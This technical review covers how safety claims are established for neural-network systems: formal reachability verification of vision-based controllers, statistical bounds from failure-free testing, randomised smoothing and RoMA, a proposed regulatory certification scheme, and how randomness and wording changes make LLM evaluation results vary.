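Verifying a network on its own is called open-loop verification. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains that in closed-loop verification, the network controls a system that changes over time, and the claim is about the path the system takes. A verification tool starts with a set of possible states, such as a range of distances and speeds. It bounds the network's output for all of them, then uses the equations of motion to calculate a set containing every possible next state. It repeats this for each time step, and the claim holds if none of the sets includes an unsafe state. Each set is usually slightly too large, and these errors accumulate, so the tool may be unable to rule out a crash that could never happen.

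The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares such tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks. In one benchmark, a car on cruise control follows another that suddenly slows down, and the tools must prove that it keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. All four did so, in between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds. Proving that a drone holds its height was harder. CORA took 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach almost an hour, while JuliaReach could not complete the proof.

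Together, the tools settled ten of the twelve benchmarks, some by finding violations. CORA settled an eleventh, balancing a pole on a cart, only after shrinking each range of starting values to 40% of its width. Nobody has settled the last, a spacecraft docking task in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft. The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025. The controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and 12 inputs, and they receive positions, speeds and angles directly, without a camera.

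A system with the same networks can pass or fail verification depending on the assumptions made about the rest of the system. In one collision-avoidance benchmark, an aircraft starts about 130 feet above another and descends at 22.5 feet per second. Networks advise the pilot, who can follow the advice with various accelerations. CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved that the aircraft avoids a near-collision if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but both found a near-collision if the pilot always makes the worst permitted choice. Similarly, a pendulum controller meets its requirement if it updates its output 20 times a second but violates it if it responds continuously.

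### When a network stands in for the camera

Cameras make closed-loop verification much harder. Katz and colleagues studied a small aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s, guided by a camera on its wing. Let p be the aircraft's distance from the centre line and θ the angle between its heading and the runway. In each time step Δt, they change as follows:

p ← p + v Δt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

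where v is the speed, L the distance between the front and back wheels, and φ the steering angle. A network estimates p and θ from the image, and the controller sets φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, using these estimates, to steer back towards the centre.

No similar formula converts p and θ into an image of the runway, so the team trained a second network, a generator, to produce one, as in VNN-COMP's benchmark with generated images of a car. Besides p and θ, the generator takes two numbers that represent other variation, such as which part of a dashed centre line is in view, so the joined networks have only four inputs. The team divided the possible positions and angles into 16,384 cells and analysed each one. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from nearly every position, provided it points roughly along the runway. Their analysis also showed that the aircraft settles near the centre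 line within 16 seconds.

The proof covers only the generator's images. The training images came from a flight simulator and showed 200 metres of one runway. Cai, Fan and Bak point out in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) that the original 200 × 360 pixel colour images had been reduced to 8 × 16 pixels in grey, and that a smaller network had replaced the first generator to make verification easier. Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs after their initial results, because the generator produced unrealistic images at the extremes. They left other weather and times of day to future work, and the proof does not cover a runway with a lorry parked on it.

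The same approach now covers emergency braking, which comes closer to a proof about a system like SMIRK. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) consider a car that must stop before reaching a stationary obstacle. The car starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 m/s and receives simulated 32 × 32 pixel images of the road. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Using a grey-image generator from earlier work, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a collision in each of the other 3,464, which took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided.

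Most of those collisions would have happened with any controller. At the benchmark's maximum deceleration of 7.9 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 57 metres to stop, and from about 32% of the starting combinations no controller could stop the car in time.

The weak point is the generator's images, which score only 0.45 on a standard measure of structural similarity (1 means identical) against simulator images it had not seen. They match the scene's average brightness but lose much of its structure. Akinwande and colleagues built a better image model, which scores 0.82 on colour images. Its extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so an engineer can tell which conditions a proof covers. With this model, they have so far settled just over 80% of the cells, and only by using a simpler network to read the images. That network's errors in estimating distance are more than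 twice those of a network of the original size. The most complete proof therefore relies on the less realistic images. Both image models imitate a simulator, and no theorem connects either to a real camera.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes this kind of argument for AI systems in general. It calls for a world model of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that the system must satisfy, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the taxiing example, the equations of motion and the generator form the world model, and staying on the runway is the specification.

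The main objection is that no adequate world model exists for most of what people want from AI. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the current state of the world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

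Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. They write that a world model need not be complete and that the detail it needs depends on the specification and the use. They also write that it should be conservative where possible, allowing for more outcomes than can really occur. In the vancomycin example, a conservative model would allow for a range of kidney function instead of one fixed value. But a dose that is safe for the weakest kidneys in the range may be too small to cure a patient with healthy ones, so a wide enough range would make the guarantee useless.

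The objection is more serious for some systems than for others. Dickson compares the proposal to the models that structural engineers use to estimate the forces on buildings and bridges. Engineers can trust the equations for an aircraft's motion along a runway in much the same way, but nobody has comparable equations for what pedestrians look like or when they will step into the road.

A more recent paper, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), reports a theorem that no fixed verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every case that complies with a policy once cases can be arbitrarily complex. This seems a weaker objection in practice. A manufacturer needs a proof for only one system, and the theorem does not rule out designing that system to be easy to verify.

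Dalrymple also directed a research programme based on these ideas at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could deliver economic value in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that it would stop investing in specialised AI systems to use its verification tools and would expand the tools themselves. It attributed the change to unexpectedly fast progress in general AI models, not to any difficulty with world models.

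The first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. World models are easier to obtain in these fields because much of what a proof has to describe is code or circuitry that people designed. For a car on a public road, engineers can only learn how well a world model fits by comparing it with real camera recordings.

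## How many tests does it take to show that failures are rare?

A formal proof covers only inputs that someone can specify, so evidence about the scenes drivers meet on real roads has to come from a sample. If SMIRK's detector makes no mistakes on 3,000 test images, its failure rate is probably low, but there may still be failures too rare to have appeared among those images.

### The zero-failure bound

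Let p be the chance of failure in one trial. If n trials are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of getting through n trials without a failure, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit. The 99% limit is about 4.6/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the 95% limit to surgeons with more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed 60 operations without a death could still have a death rate as high as 5% (3/60).

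It therefore takes about 3,000 failure-free trials to show that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. SMIRK's limit on false detections is the same rate, 0.1% per image. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ takes 3 billion failure-free trials. If each trial is an hour of operation, that is about 342,000 years. The same arithmetic determines how far driverless cars would have to be driven to show that they are safe.

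A good system can also fail such a test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. A tester who decides in advance to accept one failure needs about 4,740 trials for the same 95% limit, but has only an 8% chance of rejecting this system.

### What the bound assumes

The trials have to be independent. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 3,000 frames in five minutes, but consecutive frames show almost the same scene. If the frames come from 30 encounters with pedestrians, and the detector gets each encounter either entirely right or entirely wrong, there are only 30 independent trials. The upper limit is then about 10%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would give.

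The trials also have to resemble actual use. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a driverless car that moves to an easier operating domain, where 9% of scenarios are adverse instead of 14%. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new domain, adding 1,000 from the old one raises a cautious assessor's confidence only from 84% to 90%.

The system must also stay the same. A developer who finds a failure may want to fix it and start counting again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites a result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure on record and assume that the fix changed nothing. In one of the paper's calculations, a single failure raises the required number of trials from 4,602 to 9,229. This caution seems especially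 sensible for a neural network, because retraining can change its output for any image, not just the one it got wrong.

Finally, the person or program checking the results has to recognise failures. If the checker misses half of them, n trials with no recorded failures support an upper limit of only 6/n on the failure rate.

### Why testing alone cannot reach one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 set out the problem for software in aircraft and other life-critical systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this limit runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before failing. Observing a single failure would take on average 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies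 running at once, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

Developers can try to save time by removing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs. But each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the last, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

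Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli show how hard it would be to notice such joint failures in a very reliable system. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Engineers who concluded that the versions were independent would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. They could easily make the same mistake with several neural networks trained on similar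 images.

Systems that act rarely and run quickly are an exception. A system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to process it could complete enough tests for the same target in 16 days. This does not help with flight controllers or car cameras, because they handle ten or more inputs every second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. For an assessor who starts with no particular opinion and sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

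R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system therefore has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and about a 0.1% chance of running another million. An assessor could start with a more favourable prior, but the conclusion would then depend almost entirely on that prior. In one of their examples, an assessor who concludes after 1,000 hours that the system has a 50% chance of surviving a million must already have put that chance at 46% before the test began.

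Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to think the target is not excessive. Even at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years, counting only one of the critical systems on each aircraft.

Computers have become much faster since then, and simulators can run very large numbers of tests. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this has helped, but add that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulator and the program that judges the results are correct. They also reject the fixed limits, such as 10⁻⁴ per demand, that other writers had attributed to them. The strongest claim anyone can support depends on the system and the other evidence about it.

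### Adding evidence from before the test

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor uses that other evidence but states only the beliefs it supports, for example "there is a 90% chance that this software contains no faults". Many complete priors are consistent with such a statement, and the assessor reports the most pessimistic prediction that any of them gives.

Let θ be the probability that the software is fault-free, k the number of tests it has passed, and m the number of future uses. If the software does have faults, let x be its failure rate. The probability that all m uses succeed is then at least

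min over x of [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)^(k+m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)^k]

With θ = 0.9, this works out at 97% for as many future uses as there were tests, and 93% for ten times as many. The assessor with no opinion would get 50% and 9%. The prior evidence makes a large difference, but 93% is still far below the certainty required in aviation.

The prior confidence that the software is fault-free also has to be justified. Salako and Muhammad note that with this type of prior, a single observed failure reduces the guaranteed probability to zero, because the software is then certainly not fault-free and nothing else in the prior limits how high its failure rate might be. This makes the approach hard to apply directly to a learned detector. Nobody can be 90% sure that SMIRK's network never misses a pedestrian when its requirements allow it to miss 7% of them.

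*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests getting the strong prior from a separate safety subsystem that contains no machine learning. Such a subsystem could be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods and still be sufficient to avoid accidents. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes another approach, confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with a limited deployment and uses the safe operation so far to justify the next period of use. This requires predicting only a short time ahead, but the first passengers and pedestrians bear a risk that nobody has yet measured well.

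When the prior evidence is weak, the conservative method can require about ten times as many trials as a fully specified prior. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 trials without a failure give a 99% chance that the next 46 will also succeed. Salako and Muhammad kept only that prior's probabilities that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, or above 10⁻⁴. In the worst case consistent with those three probabilities, the same assurance requires 46,861 trials.

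Some statisticians think such caution is a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is better to be "candid than conservative", because a deliberately pessimistic estimate can lead to bad decisions. For example, an inflated failure rate for a new emergency brake could lead a regulator to keep an older, worse one. This argument is good when the decision is a comparison between two options, but weaker when a supplier provides both the system and the prior.

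According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), if the assessor allows for the possibility that test results are correlated, conservative confidence rises with each success at first, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero. This is because a very long run of successes would also be expected if each test largely repeated the one before.

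### Certificates from random noise

Testers can guarantee independence if they generate the variation themselves. One way to do this is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described a well-known form in 2019. Testers make many copies of an image, add separate random noise to each, run the network on every copy, and take the most common answer. This procedure is itself a classifier, called the smoothed classifier.

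Suppose the network answers "pedestrian" for a share q of all possible noisy copies, where q is more than half, and the noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier then provably gives the same answer for every image within a distance

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

of the original. Here Φ⁻¹(q) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share q of a normal distribution lies, and distance means the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. Nobody knows q exactly, but the zero-failure bound gives a lower limit. If 3,000 noisy copies all produce "pedestrian", q is at least 0.999 with 95% confidence. For σ = 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.77.

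The result covers every image within that radius, including those designed by an attacker, and the only uncertainty comes from the sampling. The method also works for networks far too large for the verifiers in VNN-COMP. But in a 100-by-100-pixel colour image, a radius of 0.77 allows a change of only about one brightness step if all 30,000 values change together. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the car would have to run the network many times for each decision, and the network would have to recognise pedestrians in noisy images.

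### RoMA and gRoMA

RoMA, short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment, gives a different kind of result. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, estimate how often random changes to one image would make a network confidently wrong. They do not try to rule out every bad change, because they are interested in accidental disturbances, such as a scratched lens, and not in attackers. The method needs no access to the network's weights. It has four steps:

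1. Make random copies of the image, changing each pixel value by at most ε. Levy and Katz typically use 1,000 copies and ε = 0.04, or about ten brightness steps.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest score that it gives to any wrong class.
3. Use a statistical test, the Anderson–Darling test, to check whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they do not, replace each score s by (s^λ − 1)/λ, known as the Box–Cox transformation, with λ chosen to bring the scores closer to normal. Test again, and stop without a result if they still fail.
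4. Calculate the mean and standard deviation, and use the normal distribution to work out how often a wrong class would score above a chosen threshold.

In the example, the scores have a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so roughly 4% of random changes would produce a confident mistake.

With RoMA, the tester does not have to wait for failures to occur. If the threshold were six standard deviations above the mean, RoMA would report a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ from just 1,000 altered copies of an image. But the highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is usually little more than three standard deviations above the mean. Everything beyond that is extrapolation, which the Anderson–Darling test can't check because there are no data there. If one altered copy in 100,000 triggered a separate kind of failure,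 a sample of 1,000 would miss it 99% of the time, and RoMA could then report a rate 10,000 times too low.

There are reasons to doubt that the scores are normal so far out. They lie between 0 and 1, whereas a normal distribution has no limits, and Levy and Katz found normal scores for fewer than 13% of 10,000 test images before the transformation. With the transformation, RoMA produced a result in 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another.

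RoMA evaluates one image at a time. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends it to a whole category, such as all images of aeroplanes. It draws a sample of images from the category, runs RoMA on each one that the network classifies correctly, and averages the scores. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the probability that this average is far from the true average for the category. With 100 images per category, the scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes.

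These percentages are easy to misread. The team allowed an error of five percentage points, which is ten times the estimated failure rate for cats. To apply Hoeffding's inequality, it also assumed that the scores lie within five standard deviations of their mean, which again relies on a normal distribution. gRoMA excludes the 6.3% of unaltered test images that the network misclassified, so these mistakes do not lower the score. A type of image that makes up 3% of a category has about a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of 100.

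### How accurate the estimates are

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with an exact method that divides the input space into regions and calculates the share of that space that violates a property. The exact method finished within 24 hours for six small networks, and RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact result for all six. For one network, the true failure rate was 10.6% and RoMA's estimate was 9.6%.

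This is a good result for common failures, but the true rates in the six networks ranged from 10.6% to 95%, so the experiment provides no evidence about rare ones. An error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than 10⁻⁹. The team also ran RoMA on five of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, where it took at most 16 minutes. The exact method did not finish on those networks, so nobody knows how accurate RoMA's estimates are.

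The team also tried RoMA on language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. When the reviews contained typing errors, the scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation. RoMA's estimate for one model was still close, at 94.44% against 94.61% from an exhaustive check. Here too, failures were common enough to appear in an ordinary sample.

### A proposal to certify by statistical test

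In April 2026, Levy and Perl proposed making these tools the basis of regulation. In the first stage, a public authority would set δ, the highest acceptable failure rate, and ε, which defines the variations in input that the system must handle. They compare δ to a speed limit, which depends on how many accidents society will tolerate, and say engineers cannot make that decision on society's behalf. In the second stage, RoMA and gRoMA would calculate an upper limit on the system's failure rate, and the system would pass only if that limit was no higher than δ. A developer would have to repeat the test after any material update.

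The first stage seems valuable whatever happens to the second. The law sets no threshold δ, and publishing one would give the people at risk a specific number to dispute and prevent a developer from choosing it after seeing the results.

Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an emergency braking system and set δ at 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, as in aviation. They divide this risk among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, and weight each by how often it occurs. They report no measurements for the brake. They write that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many samples are needed for 99% confidence, but they do not give the number.

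If the sample contains no failures, Hoeffding's inequality requires n = ln(100)/(2δ²) samples, while the zero-failure bound requires about 4.6/δ. The table shows both sample sizes and how long each would take to process at 1,000 images a second.

| Method | Samples for δ = 10⁻³ | Samples for δ = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 2.3 million (38 minutes) | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ (73 million years) |
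| Zero-failure bound | 4,603 (5 seconds) | 4.6 × 10⁹ (53 days) |

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many tests because it applies to any average of bounded quantities and does not use the fact that failures are rare. The zero-failure bound requires far fewer, 4.6 billion altered images, but if the claim concerns a whole category, such as all images of pedestrians, each of those images must come from a different, independently chosen photograph. Testing millions of altered copies of a few thousand photographs would show a lot about those photographs but little about others. A developer with a realistic number of photographs could therefore reach 10⁻⁹ only by assuming that the tail has the shape of a normal distribution's.

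RoMA also estimates a failure rate per altered image, while the target is a rate per hour. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 images an hour. If every mistake counted as a failure, the rate per image would have to be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the zero-failure test would take more than 5,000 years at 1,000 images a second. In practice, most hours of driving involve no imminent collision, and a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame may succeed in the next. Converting between the rates requires data on how often collisions are imminent and how mistakes cluster, which a test of altered images doesn't provide.

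Levy and Perl acknowledge many of the limits. Random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system. A badly chosen ε can produce a certificate that has little to do with real hazards. The certificate does not cover fairness, deliberate attacks or conditions outside the tested domain, and industry has not yet adopted the tools. If the scores are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing ε until they are, and stating clearly which inputs remain uncertified. Narrowing ε for this reason would undermine the first stage, because the authority is supposed to choose ε according to the conditions the system will face, and those conditions do not depend on how the scores are distributed.

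The proposal would be much easier to defend with a less ambitious δ. An authority could, for example, require that a brake fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian. A developer could show this with 99% confidence if the brake did not fail in any of 4,603 independently chosen encounters, and would not have to assume anything about the shape of a distribution.

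## What does randomness do to a test result?

A test without failures supports a claim only about the system tested, and chance can make the system in use behave differently. A developer who retrains a network on the same data gets different weights. A language model that screens job applicants or advises patients usually picks its words partly at random, so a single run shows only one of the answers it could give. Even a model with fixed weights and no random choices can answer differently when the computer it runs on is busier.

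### Random choices in training

Training usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order. The computer generates the random weights and order from a number called the seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence. Many different sets of weights give almost the same average error, and the seed influences which set training finds.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-back data. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard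 deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the altered ones.

The team found similar effects in medicine. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed only in the random weights at the start of their final training stage. Their results varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Ten copies of a skin-disease classifier also seemed to differ in how well they handled one skin type, although the team describes that result as exploratory.

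A mismatch between the training data and the real world, a common explanation for failures in use before this study, should by itself make identically trained copies fail in much the same way. Because the copies failed differently, an approval based on stress tests covers only one set of weights. A developer who retrains the network has to run those tests again, even if the code, data and ordinary test score stay the same.

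### Random choices in the answer

SMIRK's detector makes no random choices once its weights are frozen, but most language models do. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain the process. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

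The program then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. T is a setting called the temperature. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at T = 1 and a 97% chance at T = 0.3. At T = 0, the program always takes the token with the highest score.

A model calculates each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already chosen, so one different word can change everything that follows. The consequences are greater when the model also takes actions. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-service agent that receives the same message twice might ask a question the first time and pass the case to a human the second time.

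In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how much results varied between runs on 99 programming problems. They ran each of 16 models five times on each problem, mostly at a temperature of 0.3, and an automatic judge marked every program. On average, a model passed all five times or failed all five times on about 80% of the problems, and passed some runs but failed others on the remaining 20%.

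### Differences between computers

A temperature of zero removes the random draw, but it does not guarantee identical answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which a large open model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

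The main cause is that a server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how many people are using it. The software divides its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. When two tokens have almost the same score, the rounding can change which one scores higher. The laboratory rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts then matched. In a separate speed test, the improved version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

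Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much such differences can affect a score. They ran four models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. With the usual 16-bit numbers, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or about three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation fell to zero on the competition and 0.1 points on the larger set.

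### Identical questions, different answers

These effects matter most for cases that are hard to decide. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 US appeal cases in which the judges had disagreed, and asked each of three commercial models 20 times per case which party should win. Even at temperature zero, Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in them; the answers differed in the weight they gave to the arguments.

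Those models are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They scored a model's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it succeeded. This gives 1 for a model that always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 for one that succeeds four times out of five. Consistency remained low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The result covers only two sets of tasks and one way of connecting the models to their tools.

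The rest of the system can greatly affect how much results vary between runs. *ALLMTS* (2026) compares methods for deciding how urgently patients need care, with ten runs on each of 50 scenarios. When the model searched the web, its decision changed between runs in 13 scenarios. A system that worked through a selected clinical guideline step by step gave the correct level of urgency in all ten runs for 47 of the 50 scenarios.

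### Small changes in wording

Users also phrase the same request in different ways. Levy and Perl argue that this undermines approval based on benchmarks. They write that "leading" language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests "at rates of 5–20 percent" after minor changes in wording.

The figure comes from *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025), which Perl also co-wrote. They took 160 harmful requests and wrote each in 20 ways, with changes such as capital letters or different punctuation. They gave these to 11 open models, many of them small, and used another model to score the 35,200 responses. They then calculated each model's average safety score for each of the 20 wordings. The gap between a model's best and worst averages was at least 5% for most models and reached 20% for Mixtral 8x7B.

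The original result therefore differs from Levy and Perl's summary in two ways. The experiment included none of the leading commercial models. It also measured a gap between average scores, not the share of requests on which a model switched between refusing and complying. That share could be larger, because opposite switches on different requests cancel out in the averages.

Some of the gap could also be chance, if the models chose their words at random. Suppose that 16 of the 160 requests could go either way with equal probability, whatever the wording. The best and worst of 20 runs would then typically differ by nearly 5 points. Stanovsky and colleagues found statistically significant differences in a median of 24% of the pairs they compared, so chance probably does not explain everything. Running each wording several times would separate the effect of wording from chance.

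Job applicants face the same problem with the layout and style of a CV. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, varied the presentation of CVs but kept the evidence of competence the same. Of the six open-model set-ups they tested, the one best at identifying stronger candidates still reversed 29.6% of its choices between two candidates. Another reversed 41.4%. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports that four models chose the stronger of two CVs significantly more often when it came second. Repeating the comparison in the same order would not reveal this bias, so a tester has to swap the CVs as well.

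### How a test has to change

If a system has an independent 5% chance of error on each run, its chance of getting the same case right ten times in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A system that is always right on 95% of cases and always wrong on the other 5% has the same 95% average accuracy. A tester who runs each case only once cannot tell the two systems apart. The table compares them in a test of 100 cases with ten runs each.

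| | Every case has a 5% chance of error | 5% of cases always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 95% | 95% |
| Cases right in all ten runs | 60% | 95% |
| 95% margin of error for the average on new cases | ±1.4 points | ±4.3 points |

The margins differ because the second system's score depends entirely on which cases the tester happened to choose. Zhou and colleagues give the general formula for N cases with R runs each:

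Var(score) = (σ_b² + μ_w/R) / N

Here σ_b² measures how much the success rate differs between cases, and μ_w is the average variance between runs of the same case. More runs per case reduce only the second term, while more cases reduce both.

Evaluators often mistakenly treat all N × R runs as independent trials. In the programming experiment, this made the margins of error about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With correct margins, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking of models were too close to separate. Even unlimited runs per problem would have narrowed the margins by only 14% for the median model. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend doing two or three runs per case in a pilot, to measure both terms, and spending the rest of the budget mainly on new cases.

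They also calculate the number of runs per case that gives the most precise score for a fixed budget:

R* = √(μ_w c_p / (σ_b² c_g))

where c_p is the cost of preparing a new case and c_g the cost of one run. In their data, five runs were best if a new case cost about 88 times as much as a run. This could easily happen in medicine, where specialists may have to agree on the right answer.

Repeating a test is more valuable when comparing two models. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that similar models tend to find the same questions difficult, so much of the variation between questions cancels out when both answer the same set. The remaining variation is mostly between runs. On a test of 164 programming questions, the smallest difference an ordinary comparison can detect is about 11 percentage points. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over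 many runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

The right acceptance rule depends on the claim. One run on each of many new cases is enough to test a claim about the average failure rate in future use. Each trial then includes both a new case and new random choices, so the zero-failure bound still applies. To support a claim that the system is dependable for each person, testers need to run each case many times. Ten correct runs on one case show with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below 26%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 correct runs.

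An authority could require that a minimum share of cases succeed in every run, and fix the number of runs and wordings in advance. The number of runs matters because a system with an independent 5% chance of error on each run would pass 77% of cases with five runs each, but only 60% with ten. Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest minimum levels of consistency before an organisation moves an agent from a pilot into full use, with stricter requirements for agents that act without human review. The tests also need repeating when a supplier changes the model. Zhou (2026) warns in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that the product's behaviour can then change even if its own code does not.

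### Equally accurate models and the person judged

Two equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. If one model accepts an applicant and the other rejects them, an average score matters little to that applicant. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, two copies of the image classifier disagreed on an average of about 16% of the ordinary photographs, although their overall scores were almost identical. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) gives a hospital example, in which one model could recommend monitoring a patient and another could recommend intensive care.

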